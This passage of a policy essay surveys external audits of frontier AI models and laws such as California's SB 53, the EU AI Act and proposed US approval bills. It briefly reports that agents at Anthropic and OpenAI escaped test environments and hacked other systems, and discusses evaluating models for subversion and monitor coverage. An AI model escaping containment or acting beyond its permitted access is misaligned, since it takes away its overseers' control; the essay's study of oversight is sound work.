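Short deadlines also weaken reviews. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's concern that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The six-week and four-month pilots are a large improvement, especially because they aren't tied to a launch date.

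Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testers who arrive just before release are too late for some problems, such as the Hugging Face incident. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and a tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

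### Proposals for better audits

Apollo Research and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, disagree about what reviewers should do first. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims, evaluators try to verify or disprove them, and the results become public. Much of this proposal follows auditing in other high-stakes industries.

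Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that there is not yet enough to audit, because developers' claims are too vague to verify and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

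The claims in Apollo's pilot suggest that both are partly right. A single clear example would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is hard to say what evidence would settle the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, so Apollo will have to do some of Cotra's science before it can audit that claim. The redactions at Anthropic show how difficult her approach will be, because the most informative evidence may also be the most commercially valuable.

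Other remedies are easier to adopt. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, so that readers can compare assessments. Cooling-off periods also make sense, because people in this field often move between oversight work and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's AI law, lists one author who now works at Anthropic and one adviser who now works at OpenAI.

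Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because every reviewer who holds a developer's secrets is another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

None of these measures changes who selects the reviewer or who can end the review. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers to them, much as a court appoints an expert. But a company could leave the fund, and only a law can give reviewers a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

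### What the law can stop

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

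SB 53 has no approval step, so California can't block a model on the grounds that the evidence is weak. But the law makes a company's own gate more binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework under the law, states that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If OpenAI ignored that rule, the state's attorney general could seek a fine. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company earning $50 million a day from a new model would recover in about half an hour.

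Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, so these powers are mostly a threat to close the European market afterwards.

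The Commission may soon test how far the law applies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU can act against a released model but has much less power over the internal testing in which these incidents happened.

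The US government has no comparable power over releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, ideally before the models become public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, emphasises that the government invites developers to take part but can't compel them.

| Rule | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
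|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers publish and follow a framework and report incidents | No, but the state can fine a developer afterwards |
| New York and Illinois laws | Follow California's model | That model has no approval step |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Lets the Commission evaluate, restrict and fine | Not by withholding prior approval, but the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |
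| US testing framework | Offers tests of hacking ability | No |

These rules are aimed at developers of general-purpose models, mainly the most capable ones. The retailer only rents its model, so it has to arrange its own audit of the refund agent.

### Bills that would require approval or testing

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a legal release gate because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would move the burden of proof to them. If the government could block models but developers didn't need approval, they could release a model unless the government found a reason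 to stop it in time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal standing that METR and Transluce lack. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace holds, those 18 months would bring about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

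Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Some of the pressure for mandatory rules now comes from the industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release "at the true frontier", in addition to the developer's own tests and independent assessments. It also recommends giving governments the authority in advance to impose conditions on a release and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power.

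Microsoft's proposal would require a test, but its executive summary does not say that every frontier model needs permission for release. A government could therefore test a model, find it dangerous and publish the result, and the developer could still release it unless the law attached a consequence. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since tests that apply only to "frontier-defining" models would burden whoever leads the field. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and limiting the tests to a few models would keep costs low for smaller companies.

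### The case against mandatory approval

The most serious objection is that an agency would have no established standard for approving a model. Cotra's account of the science implies that regulators can't yet measure the risk of losing control any better than the companies can. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay could leave society exposed. An agency without a good test might approve any model submitted with enough paperwork. Supporters can reply that someone makes the decision anyway. OpenAI made it for Astra, and an agency with the same evidence would at least not have profited from approving the model.

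Approval would also delay useful models. OpenAI argued that defenders benefit from getting Astra before attackers have something similar. If a comparable model that anyone can download appears six months later, a two-month review takes away a third of the defenders' head start. The agency could reduce this loss through staged access, letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

Agencies have their own bias toward accepting too many false blocks, because officials will have to answer for approving a model that then causes a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they hold one back. A government that can withhold approval could also use that power to reward friendly companies or punish critical ones. A law could limit both problems by requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court, though judges would face the same shortage of standards.

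A slow gate before public release would also give developers more reason to keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders see least. That risk supports the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators, or adding a gate before internal use, more than it supports having no legal gate.

An approval law has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined. If it counts as refusal, the agency will hold back safe models until it can hire enough people who know how to test them. Most of those people already work for the developers or for the few groups that evaluate models.
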